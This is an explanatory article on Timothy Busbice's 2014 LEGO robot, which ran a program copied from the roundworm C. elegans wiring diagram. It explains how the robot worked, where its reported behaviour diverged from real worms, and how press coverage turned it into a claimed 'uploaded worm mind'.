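# Timothy Busbice's LEGO robot and the 2014 claim that a worm's mind had been uploaded

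## The worm's wiring diagram and OpenWorm before the robot

In 2013 and 2014 Timothy Busbice, a software developer who co-founded the volunteer science project OpenWorm, connected a LEGO Mindstorms robot to a program that copied the wiring of a roundworm's nervous system. From November 2014, press reports said researchers had "uploaded" the worm's brain, or its mind, into the robot. Others disputed this, since the program contained little about the worm beyond which nerve cells connect to which, and how many times.

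The builders' claim was narrower than the headlines, though still a large one. In O'Reilly's *The Robotic Worm*, a chapter from October 2014, they asked whether a brain's wiring, apart from what happens inside its cells, gives rise to behaviour. They answered with a "resounding yes, at least for simpler animals". How far the robot supports that answer depends a good deal on what the wiring diagram contains.

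### The animal and its map

*Caenorhabditis elegans* (*C. elegans*) is a transparent roundworm about 1 mm long that lives in soil and eats bacteria. The Cambridge biologist Sydney Brenner proposed it as a research animal in 1963, and it later became the first animal to have its genome completely sequenced, according to OpenWorm's history of the field. The adult hermaphrodite has about 1,000 cells, including 302 neurons, which it uses to find food and mates and to avoid predators and toxins. OpenWorm's *Project Background* therefore presents the worm as the sensible place to start. It argues that a single yeast cell would teach too little about larger organisms, and that anyone who cannot simulate a worm has no hope of simulating a human brain.

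Besides being small, the worm is useful to study because every individual has the same neurons. Biologists have named each one (AVAL and AVAR, for instance, are the left and right members of a pair called AVA). The connections between them are also much alike from worm to worm, so researchers can learn something about other worms by measuring one. In 2014 *C. elegans* was also the only animal with a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and by how many connections. Larger maps now exist, but *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026), an essay in the neuroscience publication The Transmitter, still picks the worm for a first attempt at modelling a whole brain.

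In the 1970s Brenner's group preserved worms in fixative, cut them into very thin slices and photographed the slices with an electron microscope. John White, Brenner and colleagues then followed each neuron from picture to picture, and in 1986, after thirteen years of work, published a nearly complete wiring diagram.

"Nearly" matters here. The 1986 work left a large gap among the neurons of the ventral cord, the nerve bundle along the worm's belly, and later compilers filled it by assuming that a few well-traced neurons were typical of the rest. Varshney, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, went back to the original material, added new electron micrographs and removed the inconsistencies. Their version covers 279 neurons. It omits the 20 in the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, and three that make no synapses. *C. elegans*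 researchers have used it widely since; *Vulnerability-Based Critical Neurons, Synapses, and Pathways in the Caenorhabditis elegans Connectome* gives its size as 6,393 chemical synapses and 890 gap junctions. (At a chemical synapse one neuron releases a substance that acts on another; a gap junction is a channel that joins two neurons electrically.)

Even this version is incomplete. Varshney and colleagues sampled some nerve cords too sparsely to catch every chemical synapse, and gap junctions are hard to see in ordinary electron micrographs. They also pieced the diagram together from partial images of three worms, one of them a male, so it doesn't exactly match the nervous system of any single worm.

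### What the diagram records and what it omits

The connectome can be written as a table with one row and one column for each neuron. The entry *A*ᵢⱼ is the number of contacts from neuron *i* to neuron *j*. For chemical synapses the table is asymmetric, because a neuron such as AVAL may contact another many times and receive nothing back. For gap junctions Varshney and colleagues made it symmetric, since electron micrographs cannot show whether current flows one way only. Every contact counts as one, whatever its size. If a sending site faces two neighbouring cells and the micrograph does not show which of them receives the signal, a contact is counted for each.

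These entries are the synapse counts that Busbice later used as the strengths of his links. They are only a reasonable guess at strength, because nobody had measured how strongly each of these synapses drives the receiving cell.

The table also omits the sign of each connection, which is a more serious gap. A synapse can excite the receiving neuron, inhibit it, or modulate it more slowly, and the worm's electron micrographs do not show which. All the numbers in the table are therefore zero or positive. Varshney and colleagues needed signs for one of their analyses, so they made what they called a rough guess from data on which neurotransmitter genes each neuron switches on. A wrong sign turns a strong inhibitory link into a strong excitatory one, even if the count is accurate.

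Much of the worm's signalling also takes place outside the synapses on the map. The worm produces more than 250 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules whose effects on its cells are mostly unknown, according to Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues (2014), in *OpenWorm*. In their example, a worm changes its crawling speed when it meets food. This change depends on dopamine, so a model without dopamine signalling will not reproduce it, however accurate its wiring. A better-studied case comes from the stomachs of crabs and lobsters, where about 30 neurons run two rhythms, one that squeezes the exit to the intestine and one that grinds food. Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate* describes how Eve Marder of Brandeis University and others found that certain neuromodulators, chemicals that linger around neurons and alter how they behave, can make a neuron switch from one rhythm to the other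 without any change in the wiring.

Finally, the map is a snapshot. Neurons in adult animals keep changing the strength of their connections, and learning depends on those changes.

Anyone who wants to run the diagram as a program must also decide how a neuron responds to its input. In most animals, neurons send spikes, pulses of voltage that occur at full size or not at all. Most worm neurons are thought to use graded signals instead, in which the voltage rises and falls by degrees as the input changes. *Reduced Ca2+ transient amplitudes may signify increased or decreased depolarization* notes one reason, which is that the worm has no voltage-gated sodium channels, the pores in the cell membrane that produce spikes in mammals. Biologists long believed that no worm neuron spiked, until recordings from AWA, a neuron for smell, showed spikes. *C. elegans enteric motor neurons fire synchronized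 action potentials* (Jiang, Su and colleagues, 2022) then reported spikes in AVL and DVB, two neurons that trigger defecation. These spikes depend on calcium and are nearly 400 milliseconds wide. The same paper lists several other kinds of motor neuron, including VA and VB, that produced no spikes in recordings. Busbice's program made all 302 neurons fire on reaching a threshold, although only a few of the real ones are known to spike.

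### The argument over what a connectome explains

Neuroscientists were arguing about the value of this map well before the robot. In 2012 Anthony Movshon of New York University debated Sebastian Seung of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, then perhaps the most famous advocate of mapping the human brain in the same way. Movshon cited the worm as evidence, arguing that biologists had had its connectome for decades and still had no comprehensive model of how its nervous system produces behaviour. According to Scientific American, he acknowledged that the map had been the basis for elegant experiments, but said "that connectome by itself has not explained anything".

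Cornelia Bargmann of Rockefeller University, who had studied the worm for more than two decades, was in the audience. Her reply to people who say nobody knows anything about how the worm's brain works was "Yes, we do!" She said biologists had learned much of what they know about the worm's rapid behaviours by using the connectome, and that her own group looks to the wiring diagrams for hypotheses in every experiment.

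The best evidence that the wiring diagram is useful comes from work that Martin Chalfie did in Brenner's laboratory in the 1980s. A worm wriggles backward if something touches its head and forward if something touches its tail. Chalfie combined the wiring diagram with earlier evidence and predicted that one set of interneurons (neurons that pass signals between other neurons) handled forward movement and another set backward movement. He then killed those cells with a laser, and the results supported his prediction. Chalfie called the wiring diagram "absolutely critical" to this work, but he needed the laser experiments to show what the cells did. Scott Emmons of Albert Einstein College of Medicine, who mapped the tail of the male worm, said that behaviours more complex than a quick reflex involve networks that nobody can interpret just by looking at them.

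Many in the field came to describe a connectome as "necessary, but not sufficient". Oliver Hobert of Columbia University compared it to a road map, which shows where cars can drive but not when or where they are driving. Bargmann opposed a crash programme to map bigger brains because she thought neuroscientists were not yet good enough at reading the maps.

The two camps were closer than the quotations suggest. Movshon complained that the map did not explain behaviour on its own, and Bargmann said only that it made the right experiments possible. Busbice went well beyond her position with his "resounding yes". He left out the experiments and claimed that running the wiring is enough to produce the behaviour of a simple animal. If a robot had shown this, it would have answered Movshon's complaint far more completely than Bargmann tried to.

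### Simulation, emulation and upload

Much of the later quarrel was over words that people used loosely. A simulation is any model that imitates some of what a system does. An emulation is a simulation whose parts correspond to biological parts of the original, so it reproduces how the original works as well as some of its behaviour. An upload is an emulation of one particular animal or person, including what that individual had learned.

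The worm's retreat from a touch on the head shows how the three differ. Around 2004, a group at Hiroshima University built a virtual worm that backed away from a virtual poke. The group knew the neurons but not the strengths of their connections, so it used a machine-learning algorithm to find strengths that produced the retreat. This virtual worm is a simulation, and its retreat is weak evidence about real worms because the strengths were chosen to produce it.

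An emulation would back away because its model touch neurons acted on its model interneurons with the strengths and signs found in the animal. One could check this by ablation, destroying or switching off a chosen neuron to see which behaviour changes. Deleting the interneurons for backward movement should stop the model from backing away, as destroying them did in Chalfie's worms.

If an experimenter tapped a worm repeatedly until it stopped reacting, an upload of that worm would also ignore the tap, while an upload of its untrained sibling would back away. Making the first upload would require reading the trained worm's connections after its training. The published connectome does not contain this information because it is a composite of three animals, with no record of what any of them had learned.

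Busbice himself usually said "emulate". In *Building artificial connectomes* (2016), he wrote that he had "emulated the C elegans connectome" in robotics, with a simple neuron model. Taken literally, that claim is about the wiring diagram, which a program can copy faithfully without emulating the worm.

### OpenWorm and Timothy Busbice

OpenWorm aimed to build something much closer to an emulation. It grew out of a New Year's resolution to simulate the worm's whole brain, which Giovanni Idili, a software engineer, posted on Twitter on 1 January 2010. Stephen Larson, then a doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego, read the message. A year later, he put out a call for volunteers for another project, the Whole Brain Catalog. Idili answered and brought in a fellow engineer, Matteo Cantarelli, and the three agreed to start OpenWorm. Busbice had answered the same call, and OpenWorm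 names him as a co-founder. Within weeks, they were joined by Andrey Palyanov and Sergey Khayrulin, two Russian researchers who already had a moving worm model.

The volunteers planned to model individual neurons and muscle cells and let the worm's movement emerge from their interaction. OpenWorm explains this choice using the example of the worm's crawl. The crawl looks like a travelling wave, so a programmer can imitate it with sine functions, but the imitation fails as soon as the worm has to turn, and each fix makes the model more brittle. By late 2014 the project had a simulated body with 95 muscles in a simulated liquid, a program called Geppetto for joining the different models, and a three-dimensional reconstruction of all 302 neurons with their known synapses. The neurons did not yet have realistic electrical behaviour.

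OpenWorm had also considered how to judge a virtual worm. Szigeti and colleagues, writing for the project in November 2014, planned to compare a model's speed, rate of reversals and turns with a database of recordings from real worms. They also discussed a stricter test, proposed by the computer scientist David Harel, in which an expert tries to distinguish unlabelled data from a real worm and a simulated one. They thought that identical behaviour would still be "necessary, but not sufficient", a phrase others had used about the connectome. If the parts inside a model do not correspond to parts of the animal, biologists cannot relate it to anything they measure in the laboratory.

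In spring 2014 the group raised money from the public on Kickstarter, the crowdfunding site, for WormSim, a simulated worm that anyone could watch in a web browser. The Register's *What's that PARASITE wriggling inside my browser?* (2014) reported that the code had 36 contributors then. The campaign had raised $121,076 by 19 May, according to EarthSky's *Crowd-funded project aims to build world's first simulated organism*. The full model was still far from finished, and four years later Sarma, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *OpenWorm*, called its level of detail inadequate for biological research.

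Busbice's background was in software. An early list of the core team on web3.lu, a personal website, describes him as senior application development manager at a firm called Micro Solutions, and he calls himself "an author, connectomic engineer and entrepreneur" on his GitHub page. Elektor's *A Worm Brain Powering a LEGO Robot* (2014) reported that he had been trying to turn a connectome into a working program for more than 20 years, at first with invented networks that by his own account "did not yield any meaningful results". He co-authored an OpenWorm conference abstract in 2011, but he is not one of the ten authors listed on the project's November 2014 paper, which does not discuss the robot.

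OpenWorm's documentation lists the robot among software that the public could try. It describes a simplified "connectome engine" linked to a LEGO machine, which the project made to get "practical experience playing with dynamics that come from the connectome".

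## How the robot worked and what it did, 2013–2014

In August 2013 Busbice bought an early educational version of the LEGO Mindstorms EV3, a robot kit that cost about $350. Its small Linux computer had four sockets for sensors and four for motors. He built a vehicle with one motor on each side and plugged a sonar, a sound sensor and two push switches into the sensor sockets.

The simulated nervous system ran on a laptop, not on the robot. The laptop, a Lenovo T420 according to Elektor, read the robot's sensors over Wi-Fi and sent wheel speeds back over Bluetooth. Busbice wanted a separate program for every neuron, so he had to wait years for 64-bit computers that could run that many at once.

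Most of the technical detail comes from an unsigned copy of a write-up that appeared on an unrelated blog in December 2014. The write-up is probably *Extending the C. Elegans Connectome to Robotics*, a paper by Busbice that a later hobby project, *Nematoduino mk2 C. elegans robot*, cites as the basis of its design. It agrees on the main design with the builders' chapter in O'Reilly's *BioCoder #5* (2014) and with Busbice's 2022 post *What is Connectomic AI?*. The unsigned copy is the only source for many of the exact settings, including the firing threshold of 15.

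### From sensor to neuron

An input program on the laptop checked the four sensors every 100 milliseconds. When a reading crossed a limit, the program sent a fixed value to the model neurons Busbice had chosen for that sensor.

| Sensor | Trigger | Stands for | Neurons stimulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | Object within 20 cm | Touch on the nose | ASH and FLP pairs, four OLQ (8 in all) |
| Sound sensor | About 40 decibels or more | Food | ADF, ASG, ASI, ASJ, AWA and AWC pairs (12) |
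| Front switch | Pressed | Harsh touch near the head | FLP and BDU pairs, SDQR (5) |
| Rear switch | Pressed | Harsh touch near the tail | PVD and PVC pairs (4) |

These lists mostly follow the biology. According to William Schafer's review *Mechanosensory molecules and circuits in C. elegans* (2014), ASH and FLP are the neurons a worm mainly needs to back away from a head-on collision, and FLP, BDU and SDQR all help it detect harsh touch to the head. PVC is an exception because it is an interneuron that promotes forward crawling, so the rear switch partly bypassed the sensory neurons and activated the movement circuit directly.

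The program checked only whether each sensor's reading had crossed a limit, so an object at 19 cm had the same effect as one at 2 cm. Busbice set the sound sensor's limit at 40 decibels after finding that, with a lower limit, the robot's own motors or quiet talk registered as food. At 40 decibels, he could trigger the sensor by whistling or snapping his fingers.

### Inside the network

A start-up program read the connectome from a database and launched one copy of the neuron program for each cell. O'Reilly gives the number of copies as 302, one per neuron, but the write-up describes 300. Busbice left out two neurons, CANL and CANR, because he found no documented connections to them from other neurons.

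The neuron programs communicated through UDP, a simple internet protocol for sending short messages without checking that they arrive. When neuron *i* fired, it sent each of its targets *j* the synapse count from *i* to *j*. The target added this number to a running total *S*ⱼ and then followed two rules:

- If *S*ⱼ rose above 15, neuron *j* fired, sent its own synapse counts to its targets, and set *S*ⱼ back to zero.
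- If 200 milliseconds passed without a message, *S*ⱼ went back to zero without firing.

This is a simple form of the integrate-and-fire neuron, a model neuron that adds up its inputs, fires when the total passes a threshold, and resets. In more realistic versions, the total leaks away gradually. Busbice's neurons kept the whole total until the 200 milliseconds were up, then lost it all at once.

The wiring diagram did not show which connections were positive and which were negative, so Busbice also had to assign the signs. He assumed that the neurotransmitter GABA was always inhibitory, so he made connections that used it negative and all others positive. A message over a GABA connection therefore lowered the target's total.

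In the write-up, for example, the neuron AVAR, half of a pair that promotes backward crawling, adds 6 to the motor neuron AS11's total each time it fires. If AS11 receives nothing else, its total rises to 6, 12 and then 18. At 18 it has passed the threshold of 15, so AS11 fires and its total resets to zero. The total also resets if 200 milliseconds pass between two of AVAR's messages.

AVAR's other links are much weaker. It sends AS1 two values of 1, one for a chemical synapse and one for a gap junction, so AVAR would have to fire eight times to bring AS1 to 16. It would have to fire sixteen times for ADER, which receives a single 1. In the running network, these neurons also received messages from many others, and a weak link mattered mainly when several senders fired at about the same time.

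### From muscles to wheels

Motor neurons sent their values to a second program on the laptop, which kept a total for each of the worm's 95 body muscles. These muscles lie in four rows, two on each side. The program ignored the first six muscles in each row, which belong to the head, and added up the totals for the rest on each side. Each sum became the speed of the wheel on that side.

The motors accepted speeds up to 100, but Busbice found this too fast on smooth floors and capped them at 20. If the left muscles total 34 and the right muscles 12, the left wheel runs at 20 and the right wheel at 12, and the robot curves to the right. If the totals are 34 and 25, both wheels run at 20 and the robot drives straight, even though the network's output is uneven.

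Unlike the robot, a worm crawls on its side, moving in waves by contracting the muscles of its back and belly in turn. Busbice's sum combined the back and belly muscles, so it would have hidden most of such a wave even if the network had produced one.

The write-up does not explain what made a wheel turn backward. The most likely cause is a negative total, since GABA links subtract and the muscle totals in Busbice's later Raspberry Pi program could fall below zero. In a worm, inhibition relaxes a muscle, and a relaxed muscle does not push the animal backward. *Nematoduino mk2 C. elegans robot* notes that separate groups of motor neurons control backward crawling (A-type) and forward crawling (B-type). If negative totals made the robot reverse, it did so by a quite different mechanism from the worm's.

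### What Busbice reported

Sound made the robot move forward. Busbice found that stimulating the food neurons was the most effective way to start the network. A commenter on Hackaday's *Gift your next robot with the brain of a roundworm* (2014), apparently Busbice, recalled that when his wife called the robot, it "would come to her", which he found "a little freakish".

The robot had one sound sensor, and the program used it only to tell whether the noise was loud enough, so the network had no information about where a voice came from. A loud enough noise would have made the robot drive forward whichever way it was facing. Driving forward also doesn't closely match how worms behave around food, since Schafer describes them slowing down when they feel the texture of a patch of bacteria.

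The robot's response to walls impressed Busbice most and convinced him that he was simulating the animal. When the sonar detected an object within 20 cm, the robot stopped, backed up a short way, turned slightly by running one motor, and went forward again at a new angle. The backing away, at least, resembles what a worm usually does after a head-on collision.

Busbice reported that repeated tests gave similar results every time. In *What is Connectomic AI?* he added that the robot never performed the steps in exactly the same way, which he saw as another similarity to a living animal. The two statements are compatible if the sequence stayed the same while its details varied. But the neuron rule has no randomness, so the variation must have come from outside it, such as from sensor noise, the floor, or the order in which a busy laptop delivered its messages.

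Busbice also found that the network stayed active after the original stimulus ended. Many neurons connect back, directly or through others, to the neurons that excite them, so activity can keep circulating. He later described leaving an emulated connectome running for 24 hours after some initial input, then switching it off because it was clearly not going to stop. He did not specify whether this was the LEGO version. He compared the network's continuing activity to the constant activity of a living brain.

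Persistent activity is weak evidence that the program resembles a worm, because networks Busbice generated without the worm's wiring map could also stay active. In about 100 trials, he built these networks with the Watts–Strogatz algorithm, which can produce mostly local links with a few long-range shortcuts. Activity died out when a network had too few connections, and when it had too many, activity continued but drove every muscle at once. In a narrow range between the two, the network stayed active and gave different outputs for different inputs.

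Busbice reported two ablation tests that could have been better evidence. He said that removing neurons from the model gave results similar to those in live animals, but he did not name the neurons or say how the behaviour changed. He cited two papers, one on a computer model of how the worm changes its gait and the other on which synapses in its movement circuit excite and which inhibit.

A useful test would have been easy to run, since deleting a neuron only meant not starting its program. The test could have repeated Chalfie's and removed the interneurons for backward movement (AVA, AVD and AVE), which no sensor stimulated directly. The robot should then stop backing away from walls but still drive forward to sound. Removing ASH and FLP would prove little. Killing both nearly abolishes the retreat from nose touch in living worms, but in the robot they made up half the sonar's list of neurons,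 so removing them would weaken the input anyway.

The other results have similar gaps. Busbice gave no number of trials for any behaviour, and no measurements of speed, distance or turning angle that could be compared with recordings of worms. Counts would have been informative because worms do not respond the same way every time. *How Caenorhabditis elegans Senses Mechanical Stress, Temperature, and Other Physical Stimuli* puts their chance of responding to a gentle touch at about 0.8, even when the force is more than sufficient. In *Linking the connectome to action* (2020), Valencia Urbina, Cannas and Gleiser took up Busbice's design and wrote that nobody had yet analysed the model's dynamics or how they related to the robot's behaviour.

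### The touch responses run backward

Busbice reported that the robot moved forward when he pressed the front switch and backward when he pressed the rear one. A living worm does the opposite, as in Chalfie's touch experiments. Busbice's reference list includes the paper by Chalfie and colleagues on the touch circuit.

That work concerned gentle touch, but Busbice was simulating harsh touch, which partly involves different sensory neurons. Worms still move in the same directions in response to both. Schafer says that harsh touch to the tail makes worms accelerate away, and *Interlocked transcription factor feedback loops maintain and restore touch sensation* describes moving forward as the normal response to both gentle and harsh touch at the rear.

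He may have swapped the labels in one sentence, but the rest of his account makes that less likely. He wrote that for a long time he could not get a convincing response to harsh touch, which he expected to produce a strong reversal. Then he noticed in a picture of the nervous system that the PVD neurons, which he was using for touch at the rear, have branches covering most of the body. He decided the model gave them too little influence and raised "these" weights to 20, after which the robot stopped and reversed much more quickly.

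In the worm, PVD has the opposite effect. *Reverse-Correlation Analysis of the Mechanosensation Circuit and Behavior in C. elegans* reports experiments that used light to switch on these same neurons, and worms sped up when the light fell on the rear half of the body. So the one adjustment Busbice described making to improve a behaviour seems to have strengthened a response that real worms do not show.

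Which weights he raised is also unclear. He may have meant the value the input program sent to PVD when someone pressed the switch. A later remark about raising the values that "activate" the sensory neurons supports this interpretation. A value of 20 is above the threshold of 15, so PVD would fire at every reading while the switch was down. He may instead have meant the weights on PVD's own connections to other neurons. Then a single firing of PVD would push a target at rest over its threshold, whatever the real synapse count, and the program would no longer be a copy of the published map.

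### When the messages piled up

After the robot had run for eight to ten minutes, neurons in tight loops began receiving messages faster than their programs could process them, and the messages formed a queue. Busbice noticed this when he sent the command to shut the neurons down. Some kept running for a considerable time because the command was queued behind earlier messages.

Busbice thought the backlog of messages did little harm to a neuron under constant excitation, because an old message had the same effect as a new one. The backlog did matter for a neuron that received both positive and negative messages. It could be responding to old inhibitory messages while its neighbours responded to current ones, and over long runs the robot became erratic. Moving the input and output programs to a second computer helped, and he planned to spread the busiest neurons over more machines.

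The queues were one sign of a wider weakness in the design. From the start, the robot's behaviour depended partly on the laptop's speed, which has nothing to do with the worm. The 200-millisecond window was measured in real time, so a faster computer would deliver more messages within each window, and more neurons would pass the threshold of 15.

### How far "no programming" is true

Busbice has always stressed that nobody programmed the robot's behaviour. In *What is Connectomic AI?* he describes it stopping at the wall, backing up and turning, and concludes, "It was purely the connectome." He is right in the sense that he wrote no instruction for the robot to reverse when an object came near.

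The connectome specified which neurons and muscles each neuron contacts, and how many times. Busbice decided everything else, including which neurons each sensor would stimulate, how strongly, and at what distance or loudness. He chose how neurons would add up their inputs and gave them all the same threshold and time window. He also chose the rule for inhibition, the division of muscles into left and right, and the speed cap. Some of these choices, such as the neurons for nose touch, had good biological reasons, but others, such as the threshold of 15, have no counterpart in the published wiring diagram.

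Busbice could also change several settings while the robot was running, including the neurons assigned to a sensor, the sound limit and the maximum speed. Adjusting a first prototype is normal, but someone who does so while watching for worm-like behaviour may keep the settings that produce it, and the result then partly reflects that person's choices. Busbice saw this danger with the touch weights. He was unhappy with how simple the fix was, and felt that it was pulling the model away from true simulation and towards forcing the behaviour he wanted.

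His best argument is the contrast between sound and sonar. Both signals went through the same neuron rule, the same muscle sums and the same speed cap, yet one sent the robot forward and the other made it back up. The main difference was where they entered the network, so the wiring between those entry points and the muscles probably did some of the work. (The sound sensor also stimulated twelve neurons and the sonar eight, which could have mattered too.)

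Signals from the two switches went through the same wiring and, by his account, produced movement in the wrong directions. Scored only on whether it moved forward or backward, the robot matched the worm on two of four stimuli, no better than chance. This score slightly undervalues the wall response, which was a sequence of movements and therefore harder to get by luck. Even so, many networks full of loops might produce a stop, a reversal and a turn when a strong new input disturbs them.

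Busbice could have tested this with the equipment he had, but he reported no such test. He kept the connections in a database, so he could have shuffled which neuron connected to which, left the sensors, threshold and wheels unchanged, and driven the robot at the same wall. If the robot had still backed up and turned with most of the shuffled networks, the worm's particular wiring would explain little of that behavior.

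## The upload story and the objections to it, November 2014 to January 2015

Busbice did not use the word "upload" in the chapter that brought his robot to public attention. Other writers added it over the next three months, many of them working from each other's articles.

### From wiring diagram to mind

O'Reilly released the chapter on 15 October 2014. Besides his "resounding yes", Busbice wrote that the robot showed, "at a very basic level", that a connectome alone gives rise to traits seen in animals. He also listed things the program lacked, including neuropeptides and any distinction between chemical synapses and gap junctions, and said he would have to add complexity to represent the biology accurately. The press repeated the claim about the connectome far more often than the limitations he listed.

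On 16 November, Lucy Black described the robot on I Programmer, a site for software developers, under the headline "A Worm's Mind In A Lego Body". The same day, a user called mikejuk posted a summary on the technology forum Slashdot, titled *A Worm's Mind In a Lego Body*. The word "mind" was in the headline from the start, although the text underneath described a connectome "implemented as a software system". Black was also careful about the robot's behaviour, writing "It is claimed that" it acted in ways similar to the worm.

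The earliest dated use of "uploaded" appears to be from the next day, in *The Worm in the Machine* (2014), a post on the community site MetaFilter. It said Busbice had "uploaded a neural mapping, or connectome" into a Lego robot, and added that this was "not quite the Kurzweillian dream" of uploading a person's consciousness. (Ray Kurzweil is an inventor who predicts that people will one day copy their minds into computers.) "Uploaded" had its everyday meaning here of copying a file to a device. Quartz's *This Lego robot is controlled entirely by a worm's brain* also used it this way, for software. Even in that sense it was wrong, because the network ran on a laptop and the robot only received wheel speeds. The word could also mean copying a mind into a computer, and the two meanings were easy to confuse.

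Marissa Fessenden opened *We've Put a Worm's Mind in a Lego Robot's Body*, her article in Smithsonian magazine, by suggesting that if the brain is a collection of electrical signals, someone who catalogued them all might be able to upload a brain and achieve "digital immortality". She presented the worm as a simple first step in that direction and noted that the simulation "isn't exact".

ScienceAlert, which credits her article, dropped the "if". It called the brain "little more than a collection of electrical signals", described uploading a person's mind so that they could live forever, and then reported that an international team had "managed to do just that" with the roundworm. It thus presented a program based on a wiring diagram as an uploaded mind. The claim was online by 25 December, when a critic quoted it. A later revision of the article keeps the claim and notes that the simulation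 "still isn't exact".

In January 2015 CNN distributed a wire story about the robot. The Utah news site KSL ran it as *Scientists upload a worm's mind into a Lego robot*, and the Las Vegas Review-Journal as *Lego robot controlled by a worm's mind*. The story made a much weaker claim than KSL's headline. It used "upload" only once, for something that "may be possible one day" with human brains.

Busbice also contributed to the excitement. He told Gizmodo Australia that the robot responded to its environment "in the same manner as the biological worm", that he wanted to build an autonomous, "living" robot, and that having this one wander around the house was like having a pet. In these remarks he made strong claims about behaviour, but he did not claim to have copied a worm's mind.

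### Borrowed errors and missing caveats

Other outlets used different metaphors. IFLScience's *Scientists Put A Worm's Mind Into A Robot's Body* (14 December 2014) described the nervous system as "transplanted", and Silicon UK described the digital mind as "implanted". Dellinger, in *Scientists create a robot that a worm's brain controls*, wrote that OpenWorm had "uploaded the simulated brain", and Elektor said the same in slightly different words. Gizmodo made the strongest claim in its title, *This 302 neuron Lego robot might be alive*. IFLScience pointed readers to Busbice's own article but took most of its account from Gizmodo, I Programmer and Smithsonian magazine.

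Mistakes spread because the articles borrowed so much from one another. Smithsonian magazine, Gizmodo Australia, Dellinger and ScienceAlert all credited OpenWorm with mapping the connections between the worm's neurons, and ScienceAlert dated the mapping to 2014. The Cambridge group had published the map in 1986. The error made the upload story more believable, because readers could picture one team reading a worm's brain and then moving it into a machine.

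Several accounts also confused the worm's nerves with its body. The program simulated the nose neurons and the motor neurons, while a sonar sensor stood in for the nose and wheels stood in for the muscles. Smithsonian magazine and CNN reported that the sensor replaced the nose neurons, and ScienceAlert reported that motors replaced the motor neurons.

Engadget's *Lego car becomes an avatar for a worm*, published on 27 November 2014, confused the connectome with the genome. It also said Busbice had "trained" the robot to follow sound, then said in the next sentence that he had not programmed it to do that.

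A New Scientist feature, *Next year the world's first digital animal will be born*, reported Busbice's claim that he had removed the same neurons as biologists had in living worms and had seen the same changes in behaviour. It attributed the claim to him with the words "Busbice says". Engadget dropped the attribution and reported the claim as fact. The attribution was worth keeping because Busbice has never named the neurons or described the changes.

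The oddest case is the robot's response to touch. Black wrote that touching the front and rear sensors made it move "forward and back accordingly", and offered this as an example of its resemblance to the worm. But a worm moves backward when touched at the front and forward when touched at the rear. Slashdot, Smithsonian magazine, ScienceAlert and the New Statesman all repeated her sentence without noting the mismatch.

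Fessenden had mentioned that the program simplified the thresholds at which neurons fire, and IFLScience and ScienceAlert repeated this minor caveat. The robot's inability to learn was a more important limitation. Jürgen Schmidhuber, an artificial intelligence researcher in Switzerland, told New Scientist that the network was completely fixed, whereas intelligent animals store what they experience by changing their connections. Engadget also reported this limitation.

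In *Is a worm's brain in a Lego robot alive, or just creepy?*, published in the New Statesman on 16 December, Steadman (2014) also noted that the robot behaved without memory or learning. But he called it "an accurate copy of a worm's brain" and wrote that *C. elegans* works the same way in real life. Real worms do learn, so the robot's failure to learn was evidence that the copy was inaccurate.

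Some writers were more cautious. On 31 December, Wei (2014) quoted New Scientist at length in *First digital animal*. He thought people might one day look back on the worm as a milestone, but that a perfect copy of an animal's intelligence was "a long ways away".

### OpenWorm's response

People close to OpenWorm enjoyed the attention but were uneasy about its tone. Anita Bandrowski worked on the Neuroscience Information Framework, a data project at the University of California, San Diego, where Larson had been a student. In her 4 December blog post, *Worm brain in Robot body!*, Bandrowski (2014) celebrated having "captured the imagination of media types", but added, "Wish it sounded a little more like science and less like science fiction". Most of her post promoted OpenWorm's wider plan to combine models of neurons, molecules and movement in one virtual worm.

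Larson told CNN that the team had the right number of neurons, connected "in roughly the same way" as in the animal, but that the model omitted a great deal and rested on many assumptions. He thought they were "only 20 to 30 percent of the way" to where they needed to be. That estimate covered OpenWorm's whole plan, which included a simulated body with realistic physics, and he gave no way of measuring it, so it does not show how closely the robot matched a worm.

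CNN called the robot OpenWorm's "first major breakthrough". Larson described it as one of several "left-field suggestions", in which a contributor had reused the project's material, and he was surprised that it had caught so many people's attention. He said a rigid machine on wheels was interesting but "still falls short of reproducing the anatomy of the worm". His description understates the connection a little, since the contributor was one of OpenWorm's co-founders and the project lists the robot among its own software. But Larson claimed much less for the robot than Busbice did, and neither told reporters that they had uploaded a worm.

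### Kaufman's argument

The most direct rebuttal came on 25 December 2014 from Jeff Kaufman (2014), in *We Haven't Uploaded Worms*. Kaufman is a programmer, not a worm biologist, and his argument needs only a simple picture of how a neuron works:

1. Even in a simple threshold model, copying a worm takes the weights and thresholds as well as the connections.
2. Nobody knew how to read those values from a real worm. The Hiroshima group had used an algorithm to search for values that produced worm-like behaviour.
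3. Worms learn. They can learn that a certain temperature goes with food, for example, and then seek out that temperature. They do this without growing new neurons or connections, so they must be changing their weights.
4. Every existing simulation kept its weights fixed, so none could learn.
5. None had taken its weights from an individual worm, so nobody could point to a particular worm and say it had been uploaded.

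Kaufman got one detail wrong when he guessed in a footnote that Busbice had set every weight to +1 or −1, perhaps choosing the signs by what had worked for the Hiroshima group. Busbice used synapse counts as weights, as the O'Reilly chapter explains, so in his program the neuron AVAR's connection to AS11 was six times as strong as its connection to ADER. He also took the signs from the GABA rule, so his robot relied less on fitting than Kaufman supposed.

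The correction makes the robot more interesting, but the upload claim still fails because the counts combine data from several worms and don't change while the program runs.

Kaufman's third step is the weakest, because even if a worm learns without growing new connections, something other than the weights may be changing. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains*, a 2025 essay by a researcher who works on simulating the worm, explains that learning also alters properties of the neurons, such as firing thresholds. Under the copy of Kaufman's post on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI and brain emulation, one reader objected that a single number probably cannot describe a synapse, and that neuropeptides probably matter too. Someone replied that connection strengths were almost certainly necessary, even if they were not enough. These complications would make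 uploading a worm harder than Kaufman suggested, so they support his conclusion.

Kaufman also described a test that would change his mind. In an earlier LessWrong thread, *LINK: Nematode brain uploaded with success*, the proposal was to train a worm, scan it, and check that its simulation showed the learned behavior, which simulations of untrained worms should lack. His published version uses two groups of worms, trained to respond to the same stimulus in opposite ways. Researchers would scan and simulate both groups, then check whether each simulated worm responded as its living original had. He also wanted to see similar learning inside the simulation. He wrote that success would be "good progress", though nobody could yet attempt the test.

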